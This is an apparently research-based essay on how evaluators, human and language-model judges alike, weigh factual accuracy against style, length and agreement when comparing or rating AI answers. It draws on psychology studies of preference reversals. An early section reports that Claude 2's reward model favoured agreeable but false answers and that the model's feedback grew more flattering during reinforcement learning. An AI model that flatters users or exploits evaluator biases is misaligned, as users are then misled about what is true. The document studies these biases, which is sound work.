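A study can show that an answer's other qualities outweighed an error only if it establishes that the evaluator noticed the error, and few studies do. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) gave deliberately flawed answers to crowdworkers and experts, who rated answers with factual errors more favorably than short or ungrammatical ones. These judges may have cared more about grammar than about facts, or they may have missed the factual errors, since a false date is harder to notice than a short answer.

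Reward models offer indirect evidence, because researchers can change what they ask for while keeping the answers the same. Sharma and colleagues did this with the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices. When the alternative was a bare correction that gave no reasons, the model preferred the convincing, agreeing answer about a misconception 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45 per cent of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so truth alone had little effect on the model's choices. The explained corrections may have done better because they were more helpful, or because the explanation made the truth easier to recognise.

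The researchers then added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. The same reward model now scored truthful answers higher somewhat more often. It must therefore have had some information about which answers were true that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect, and to that extent other qualities had outweighed accuracy. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that could always identify truthful answers would still have picked a sycophantic one about 25 per cent of the time, because sometimes none of the 4,096 candidates was truthful. Without the added exchange, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time, and adding the exchange closed only part of that gap.

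Using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 candidate answers reduced some forms of sycophancy, including giving wrong answers to match a user's opinion, but Claude 2's feedback on people's arguments became more flattering during reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human comparisons cannot have been the only cause.

Style can affect how people vote on Chatbot Arena. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula behind the leaderboard: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The formula scores each measure much as it scores each model, so a model that wins only because its answers are longer loses that advantage in the adjusted ranking. Differences in length are measured relative to the two answers'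 combined length, so 20 extra words matter far more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

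After the adjustment for style, the rankings still reflect relevance, depth and usefulness as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length and quality may go together, for example when a longer answer works through a problem step by step. Removing the effect of length would then remove some of the effect of quality too. Still, the rankings show that voters reward things other than content strongly enough to change which model comes out ahead. An advantage of that size could easily outweigh a modest factual error, even for voters who spotted it.

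### Agreement with the user

People who prefer an agreeable answer are choosing against accuracy only when the user is wrong. The 2023 analysis of HH-RLHF did not separate cases where the user was wrong from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to open endorsement. Its judgements matched those of a majority of human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 test cases.

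The researchers found that people chose the more agreeable answer in a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The gap was larger than average for valid factual claims, at about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Endorsing a true claim is accurate, so part of the apparent preference for flattery is a preference for correct answers.

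The datasets differed sharply when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. The gap in favor of the less challenging answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the more challenging answer. Chatbot Arena voters had written the prompts themselves and were choosing between agreement with their own view and criticism of it, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only had to imagine that they had written the request. People were not reliably more careful when the stakes were higher. The gap widened from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

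Of all the comparison data, the Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims come closest to showing that people don't mind when an answer puts agreement ahead of truth. Both answers were on the screen, so many voters had presumably read at least a hint of the objection and still preferred support. But they may have thought the objection was wrong. The person concerned can reasonably dispute a judgment that they treated a friend unfairly, unlike a statement about a television's resolution. It is therefore unclear whether voters who preferred the agreeable answer were choosing against truth.

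### How firmly people hold their choices

Developers who train on comparisons assume that each choice reflects a real preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with a method from psychology. Petter Johansson and colleagues had asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

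Wu recruited 50 online annotators and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed the annotator a new page with one answer, described it as the one they had chosen, and asked for a reason. For four of the 20 pairs, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or whether the choice had been A or B. Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none.

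One pair of answers was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this rejected answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer like this. Another 69 described something from the annotator's original choice, and 71 were too vague to trace to either answer. So about a third of the time, people remembered enough of their real choice to defend it, even though they did not report the swap. Nine annotators who had reported no swaps described the trick correctly in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91 per cent figure therefore measures how often people did not object, and some of those people may have sensed that something was wrong.

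People who fail to spot a swap might still make the same choice if asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called that answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it only slightly better. Leaving ties aside, people who pick their favourite 80 per cent of the time on each occasion would repeat their choice 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people's choices are neither fixed nor random.

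To test how unreliable choices affect training, Wu reversed a random share of about 160,000 HH-RLHF comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16 per cent of the choices were reversed for a small model and when 33 per cent were reversed for a larger one. The models' accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only slightly. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10 per cent of choices reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent.

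In the earlier television example, the warm answer won 73 per cent of the time, a score gap of 1. If a quarter of the choices were reversed, it would appear to win 61.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 73 + 0.25 × 27), and the gap would shrink to 0.47. The warm answer would still have the higher score, so a check based only on which answer scores higher would not detect the reversals. Reversing the closest calls did far more damage than reversing the same number of clear ones, because the score gaps in close calls are already small.

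Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the choices reversed, the model's picks were no better than random, although its own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original choices, so this part of the experiment measured agreement with those choices, not accuracy.

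The 91 per cent is not an estimate of how many stored choices are wrong, because nobody swaps the choices in ordinary data collection. It doesn't measure the accuracy weight either, because the swap replaced one whole answer with another, and in many pairs both may have been true. An annotator who cares a lot about accuracy could miss a swap between two accurate answers, while one who doesn't care about it at all could notice the swap by remembering a single word. At most, the experiment suggests that people read and remember these answers loosely, which would tend to lower the detection rate.

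Random inconsistency shrinks the apparent weight of every quality roughly in proportion, so it would also not make accuracy look unimportant compared with style. Accuracy would seem less important by comparison only if people were less consistent about facts than about tone or length, and neither experiment tested that.

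## What behavioural economics predicts about comparing and rating

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who saw two answers at once. If the same people had scored each answer on its own, accuracy might have counted for more or for less. Psychologists and behavioural economists have been finding such differences since the late 1960s, though in judgements of bets, salaries and second-hand books rather than chatbot answers. Their results suggest that comparing two answers should help the accurate one if it makes the other's error easier to see. If the error stays hidden, comparing may make accuracy count for less, because it can exaggerate small differences in style.

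### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost exactly the same:

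Safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet ought to ask at least as much for it as for the long shot.

Across six pairs, each with a safe bet and a long shot, students chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that random mistakes could not produce such a lopsided pattern. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

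Their explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and then lower it to allow for the odds, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the safe bet, which almost always pays out, but it makes them overprice the long shot, by an average of $3.56 in this experiment. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. One participant in a later experiment said that his view of a bet's worth changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

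In that later experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, and 11 of them reversed at least once. The researchers then tried to talk them out of it. In one interview, a student chose the safe bet over the long shot three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he said he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer, and the cycle could start again. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing about this cycle, and two refused to change anything.

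Economists had good reason to doubt preference reversals, since standard theory assumes that preferences stay the same however people are asked about them. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as a problem for economics. They tested whether weak incentives, confusion or other experimental flaws could explain the reversals, but still reproduced them. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Preference reversal has the strongest replication record of any effect that bears on comparing and rating.

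It does not show that scores from 1 to 5 would reverse a comparison, because a score isn't a price. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of how attractive a bet was, like choices between bets, depended mostly on the odds, while prices depended mostly on the payoffs. For AI answers too, the kind of reply people have to give can change which features they attend to.

### The attribute that matters most

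*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) reports a different effect of the question asked, which bears more directly on accuracy. Participants read about two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 road deaths a year. One would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the more expensive programme.

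In a task psychologists call matching, other people saw the same figures without the cost of the expensive programme, and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally good. More than nine in ten wrote a figure below $55 million, which implies that at $55 million they would have preferred the cheap programme. The expensive programme saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life. Most people were willing to pay that when they chose between the programmes, but few were when they filled in the missing cost.

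The prominence effect is the tendency for the attribute people consider most important to count for more in choice than in matching, where they fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. Someone choosing between options can decide simply on the grounds that lives come before money, but to fill in a missing cost they have to decide how much money a life is worth.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* (Fischer and colleagues, 1999) traced the effect to the goal of the task. It proposed that people give the most important attribute more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal, and three studies supported this. Picking the better of two AI answers clearly involves telling them apart. Scoring a single answer fits neither goal well, but Fischer and Hawkins had already tested ratings in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the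 Prominence Effect* (1993). They found that the most important attribute influenced choices more than matching, with ratings in between.

So if evaluators think accuracy is the most important quality of an answer, it should count for more when they compare answers than when they rate them. But the prediction depends on what they think the task asks for. The crowdworkers who produced HH-RLHF had to pick the more helpful answer, and some may have taken that to mean the friendlier or more detailed one. A shopper who wants a recommendation above all will favour the warm answer, because it is the only one that recommends a television. In such cases, comparison would give extra weight to a quality other than accuracy.

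Fischer and Hawkins also found that judgements of how strongly people preferred an option behaved like choices, while judgements of what an option was worth in money behaved like matching. Asking evaluators how much better one answer is should preserve the extra weight that choices give the most important attribute. Asking what they would pay to replace the worse answer, as Whitfill and Slocum did, might reduce that extra weight. If the most important attribute is accuracy, their method, which was designed to measure the size of a preference, could give errors less weight than a plain choice does.

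Paid evaluators often have to apply a developer's guidelines instead of their own tastes. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) studied a similar job in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*. They asked 80 business students to judge ski trips on behalf of a holiday company and paid them more for following the company's values closely. Bar charts showed how much the company valued factors such as price, snow and travel time, so the researchers knew the right judgements. The students chose among three trips, rated single trips from 1 to 9, and did a matching task.

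In this study and a second one with more complicated values, people's ratings followed the company's values fairly well but gave too much weight to bad features. Their choices gave bad features even more weight, perhaps because they ruled out any trip that was worst on something. An error that an evaluator has noticed is a bad feature, so this evidence suggests it should hurt an answer more in a comparison than in a rating. But the students could see every feature of every trip, while an evaluator can't rule out an answer for an error they haven't found.

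### Seeing options together or alone

In the studies of bets and road safety, the type of reply changed. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the reply the same and changed only how many options people saw. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer who could use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the previous two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, which is joint evaluation. The rest saw only one, which is separate evaluation. All of them said what salary they would offer:

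| | 70 programs, 3.0 average | 10 programs, 4.9 average |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Candidates seen separately | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one slightly more, though that $2,000 gap could have been chance. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered far more. The shift between the two conditions was much too large to be chance.

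A developer who switches from comparisons to ratings usually changes two things at once, because evaluators see one answer instead of two and give a score instead of choosing. An experiment could separate these changes by asking people to score two answers shown together. If the scores resembled the results of ordinary comparisons, the difference between comparisons and ratings would come from seeing a second answer rather than from having to choose.

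*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an older experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues. It changed both whether people saw the options together and whether they chose or rated, much as a developer would when switching from pairwise comparisons to individual ratings. Participants were asked to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, while another gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements and chose the more acceptable one, 75 per cent preferred the unequal settlement, which paid them more. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71 per cent gave the equal one the higher rating.

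Bazerman and colleagues later found the same kind of reversal among business students judging job offers, and others have found it with salaries and political candidates. Hsee and colleagues consider it just as robust as the reversals with bets, but much of the evidence they review comes from their own circle of researchers and involves imaginary decisions.

### What the evaluator already knows

Hsee explains this with the evaluability hypothesis. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad. The students knew what a 4.9 average meant at their own university, but had little idea whether 10 programs in an unfamiliar language was a lot. They rated their understanding of the grades at 3.7 and of the programming experience at 2.1, on a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"). Students who saw only one candidate therefore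 relied on the grades, while those who saw both could easily tell that 70 programs was far more than 10.

How easy an attribute is to judge depends on what the evaluator knows about it, and Hsee and colleagues describe three cases. An evaluator who knows only that higher is better can't tell whether a single value is good, so they give every value roughly the same middling score. An evaluator who also knows the average can sort values into good and bad, but can hardly distinguish between two good ones. Only an evaluator who knows the best and worst possible values can give each value a clearly different score.

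They tested this with 294 students, each of whom rated one applicant to a university. The applicant had taken an unfamiliar foreign exam, and the students received different information about its scores. These were their average ratings of the applicant's potential, from 0 to 10:

| What the students knew | Scored 1,100 | Scored 1,200 | Scored 1,300 | Scored 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
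| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The same information can make a reversal disappear. In another study, students said what they would pay for two CD players. One held 20 discs and had 0.01 per cent distortion, while the other held 5 discs and had a cleaner sound, with 0.003 per cent distortion. Students offered more for the 20-disc player when they saw the players separately ($256 against $212), but more for the 5-disc player when they saw them together ($228 against $204). Other students, who were told that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent, offered more for the 5-disc player both separately ($222 against $177) and together ($222 against $186).

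Some differences in accuracy, like distortion figures, are hard to judge without a comparison. An evaluator who checks an answer and finds nine of its ten claims correct may not know whether that is a good result for a difficult question. If the answer beside it gets all ten right, the first one looks worse. Comparison should therefore help evaluators take accuracy into account, and so should telling people who rate single answers how accurate such answers usually are.

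By contrast, evaluators can easily judge a plain falsehood they have already spotted without a comparison. Hsee and colleagues point out that this is true of attributes with only two values, such as whether a vase is broken. But a comparison can make such a fault matter less, as in Hsee's study of second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 20,000 entries but a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one, while those who saw only one tended to offer more for the intact one, although that difference was weaker. A torn cover is an obvious fault even when seen alone, but the number of entries means little until people can see that one dictionary has twice as many, which then makes up for the tear.

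A false date in a long, thorough answer could have the same effect as the torn cover. Someone rating the answer alone might mark it down sharply, while someone comparing it with a thin but correct answer might decide that the detail outweighs the mistake. The prominence effect predicts the opposite for evaluators who put accuracy first. Both effects could be at work, and only experiments on AI answers can show which is stronger.

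Neither case covers an error that nobody has noticed. People in these studies always knew the facts. They could read the distortion figure but didn't know whether it was good. The television shopper, however, doesn't know that the warm answer is false. Evaluability is therefore different from the detection rate. Comparison can raise the detection rate only if the second answer gives the shopper information they lacked, such as the statement that none of the sets is 8K.

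From that statement, the shopper can tell that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. A contradiction is most useful to evaluators who have some way of resolving it. A shopper who can look up the specifications has a reason to do so, but one who can't may choose whichever answer sounds more confident. The crowdworkers in the misconception experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues also saw open contradictions, and they still did worse on obscure misconceptions.

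### Small differences that look large side by side

People usually choose by comparing, but live with only the thing they chose. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that this leads people to overrate small differences. A home buyer might compare a house of 3,000 square feet with one of 4,000 and expect to be much happier in the larger one. After moving in, the buyer sees only one house and thinks far less about the extra space.

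Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. They gave 3.3 for 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Other students each considered only one figure, and their predictions barely differed, at 7.1 for 80 copies, 7.6 for 160 and 7.9 for 240.

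The fourth figure was zero, and the students who compared the figures did not overrate the difference between selling no copies and selling some. That difference is one of kind, since people find it bad to sell nothing whether or not they have anything to compare it with. Hsee and Zhang call the overrating distinction bias. It should affect differences of degree, such as salaries of $60,000 and $70,000, but not differences of kind, such as an interesting job and a tedious one.

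The evidence for distinction bias is less secure than the evidence for reversals with bets. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original studies with 824 people online. They replicated the poetry result, but in the other study, where people copied and pasted lists of positive or negative words, they found no consistent tendency to overrate differences of degree. FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt.

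Many differences in style are matters of degree. Suppose two answers are both clear and polite, but one is slightly warmer and has neater headings. An evaluator who sees them together will notice the difference, but someone who received only the plainer answer would probably be just as pleased with it. If the warmer answer also contains a hidden error, comparing the two exaggerates its advantage in style without helping to reveal the error. The strong influence of length on Chatbot Arena votes fits this prediction but can't confirm it, because the votes include no ratings of single answers.

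The two television answers are a less clear case. One recommends a set and the other doesn't, which is closer to a difference of kind than of degree, so distinction bias gives little reason to expect a comparison to exaggerate it. The shopper would probably notice the lack of a recommendation even if they saw only the plain answer.

### How much comparison must reveal

In a 2018 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that neither joint nor separate evaluation is generally more trustworthy. People who see only one option may not know how valuable an important feature is, while people who see two may focus on a difference that will hardly matter to them afterwards. A seller can exploit the first weakness by hiding a rival product, and the second by drawing attention to a trivial advantage over it.

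Basu and Savani (2017), in *Choosing one at a time*, found that people made better decisions when they saw their options together than when they saw them in sequence. But people who see options in sequence still know that they are choosing among several, so their task differs from scoring a single answer.

The net effect of comparison on accuracy depends on how many more errors evaluators notice when they compare answers. In the earlier model, which uses invented numbers, style is worth 0.8 to B, one evaluator in five notices B's error, and the accurate answer, A, wins 43 per cent of the time. Suppose this is the result when people rate the answers one at a time.

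Now suppose that seeing the answers side by side doubles the apparent advantage in style to 1.6. If no more people notice the error, A's share falls to 29 per cent. To bring it back to 43 per cent, the detection rate d would have to satisfy:

0.80d + 0.17(1 − d) = 0.43

Here 0.80 is the share of people who choose A after noticing the error, and 0.17 is the share who choose it without noticing. The answer is about 0.41, so A does better in comparisons than it did in ratings if more than about 41 per cent of evaluators notice the error when comparing. If 60 per cent notice, A wins 55 per cent of the time. If comparison didn't exaggerate style at all, any rise in the detection rate would help A.

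Extra concern for accuracy would raise A's share much less. If choosing raised the accuracy weight from 3 to 4, as the prominence effect might, but the detection rate stayed at 20 per cent, A's share would rise only from 29 to 32 per cent, because four in five evaluators would still miss the error.

Ratings in practice are also less separate than the theory assumes. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, because people who judge options one after another remember the earlier ones. A paid rater who scores hundreds of answers soon learns what a typical one looks like, which gives them a reference point for length, layout and tone. But they may seldom find out which answers contained errors. Practice could then make style easier to judge without making accuracy easier to judge, even though the rater never sees two answers side by side.

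## Rating one answer at a time, and rating accuracy separately

Scoring answers one at a time may reduce the influence of style, but it does not help people find errors they would otherwise miss. Several research teams have collected both scores and comparisons of the same AI answers, and their data are more direct evidence than studies of bets and job candidates. But much of this evidence comes from language models acting as judges, and little of it concerns factual accuracy.

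### Scoring and comparing the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of short answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, for *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Thirteen crowdworkers scored 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the same answers as 500 pairs and either picked the better answer or called the two equal. Four people judged each answer or pair. Both groups had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own opinion.

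The researchers then converted the scores into choices, counting the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred and equal scores as a tie. These choices differed from the direct comparisons on 59 per cent of the pairs. When GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both ways, its results differed on 58 per cent.

These figures make the two methods look more contradictory than they are, because most of the disagreements involve a tie:

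| Result for the 500 pairs that people judged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods favoured the same answer | 27% |
| Both methods gave a tie | 13% |
| Scores tied, but the comparison favoured one answer | 28% |
| Comparison tied, but the scores favoured one answer | 18% |
| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14% |

Different people also did the scoring and the comparing, and people often disagree even when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the scores and comparisons in the table was 63.1 per cent. So people who used different methods disagreed about as much as people who used the same one. The method may still have had some effect, because each result in the table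 combines three people's judgements and should be steadier than one person's.

The researchers also showed annotators both answers together and asked them to score each one. After conversion, these scores disagreed with the separate scores on 58 per cent of pairs. The annotators gave scores both times, so seeing a second answer may have changed their judgements. But some disagreement would have appeared anyway, and measuring it would require collecting the separate scores twice.

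For a sample of 50 pairs, annotators explained their judgements. According to the paper's abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing. The example that the researchers discuss most closely shows the opposite pattern. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that followed a long list of rules, and neither answer followed them all. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of them found the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". People who scored the answers separately gave the shorter one 4, 4 and 5 and the longer one 2, 1 and 2, and complained about the rules the longer one broke.

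In another example, one answer to a simple factual question was right and the other was obviously wrong. Both methods clearly favoured the right one. A few examples cannot establish which method generally gives accuracy more weight.

The evaluation method also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5's judgements to train one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new questions. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1 per cent of the time, the score-trained model's won 39.2 per cent, and unselected answers won 33.9 per cent. When people scored the answers instead, the comparison-trained model's picks did 4.3 points better than unselected answers, and the score-trained model's did 5 points better. A developer who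 both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore see a larger improvement than ratings would show, though neither test measured whether the answers were true.

### How style affects language-model judges

Distinction bias predicts that small differences in style will matter more in comparisons than in separate ratings. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four open language models as judges. The judges first compared and scored six models' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. The researchers then had another model rewrite each losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering, and told it to keep the factual content, including any mistakes.

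After the rewriting, the answer that had originally lost won about 35 per cent of the comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, it overtook the other answer only about 9 per cent of the time. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

The researchers measured departures from each judge's original verdict, which may itself have been mistaken, so a changed verdict is not necessarily wrong. Scores could also look stable because they are insensitive, as when a judge gives every answer a 6 regardless of changes in tone or facts.

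The researchers therefore built a second test, with 400 prompts that each set three formatting rules a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. When both answers followed every rule, the judges gave them equal scores in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons, although they had that option. When one answer broke a rule or two but sounded assertive, the two largest judges became much less accurate at comparing answers. When they scored each answer separately, they could still pick out the one that followed the rules, so insensitivity alone does not explain why their scores were stable.

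However, this test scored format-following rather than truth. Anyone can count paragraphs, but a false date looks just like a correct one. The result therefore applies to faults that a judge can see but might overlook or excuse, and is little evidence about errors that a judge has no means of recognising.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found evidence that judges give too little weight to faults they have detected. They used trick answers that read well but did not follow the instruction. GPT-4o-mini identified the better answer 78 per cent of the time when it scored answers separately and 68 per cent when it compared them. The researchers then asked for explanations and read 100 that came with wrong verdicts in comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it chose.

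Comparing answers worked better when the answers were ordinary. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with human judges 69 per cent of the time when it compared answers and 52 per cent when it scored them one at a time. Separate scoring protects against bad answers that look good, but it misses some real differences in quality.

Jeong and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of pairwise comparison and separate scoring by having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the trick answers from 68 to 78 per cent, as high as with separate scoring, but lowered its agreement with people on ordinary answers from 67 to 64 per cent. It hardly changed GPT-4o's results on either kind of answer. People could do the same by writing a sentence about each answer's accuracy before choosing.

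A single score can be as unreliable as a single comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 tasks with two good answers each. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of comparisons went against the model's majority choice. Yet the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, so the models often chose a winner between answers they scored almost the same.

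Their individual scores were noisy too. About 45 per cent of the variation in scores came from random differences between runs. Yagubyan puts the margin of error on a single score at 1.2 points either way, so an answer scored 9 may be no better than one scored 8. Yagubyan chose answers that were close in quality, and answers that differed more would probably produce steadier verdicts.

These judges are all old or small models by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may be harder to mislead. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of separate scoring on trick answers was 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o.

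People may also respond differently from models. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, so there was no sign that people favoured longer answers when comparing. But all the answers were short, which left little room for padding. A human version of the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues would randomly assign people to score answers or compare them, and show half of each group a more assertive version of the weaker answer. Including known factual errors would test accuracy as well as style.

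### When ratings also miss errors

If the pairwise form were the only problem, factual errors should lower scores heavily when people rate one answer at a time. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo collected judgements of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten faults each text had, including factual errors, repetition and refusal to answer. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered a text's score.

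Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request, such as an article to be summarised, lowered it much less. Factual errors therefore had little effect even when people didn't have to choose between answers.

The people giving scores may not have noticed the factual errors, so this does not show that they thought such errors were minor. The people marking faults missed many errors too. If the analysis counts texts with unmarked errors as accurate, the scores of accurate and inaccurate texts will look more similar than they really are.

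The researchers measured how much people missed in a second experiment, with 1,500 texts. They had the models write some of the texts cautiously and others assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style of text | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
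| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about 57 per cent of the errors in cautious texts, 21 per cent in ordinary ones and 9 per cent in assertive ones. The researchers found the most errors in assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence per pair of texts, twice as much as people who gave only overall scores.

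Individual crowdworkers probably did better than these percentages suggest, because the researchers combined four judgements of each text and did not count an error that only one person marked. The researchers' own figures are also imperfect, since they checked only a sample and knew the purpose of the experiment. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

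The crowdworkers who marked faults had to say whether each text was factually incorrect. They had no reason to excuse an error because the writing was good, so placing little weight on accuracy cannot explain their answers. An assertive tone seems to have made them less likely to notice errors. A developer who replaced comparisons with ratings, or even with direct questions about accuracy, would still have this problem.

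The experiment does not entirely rule out comparison as part of the problem, because people always saw two texts at a time. Seeing both may have affected their scores, for example by drawing extra attention to small differences in style. Repeating the experiment with one text on the screen would show how much that mattered. Hosking and his co-authors chose the design because earlier research had found that raters agree most when they see several texts but score each one separately.

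### What comparisons do better

Comparisons avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. Two raters may agree about which of two answers is better, yet one scores them 3 and 4 while the other scores them 4 and 5. A rater's standards can also drift during a long session, so an answer that earned a 4 in the morning might get a 3 in the afternoon. Comparisons avoid this too, because the rater judges both answers by the same standard.

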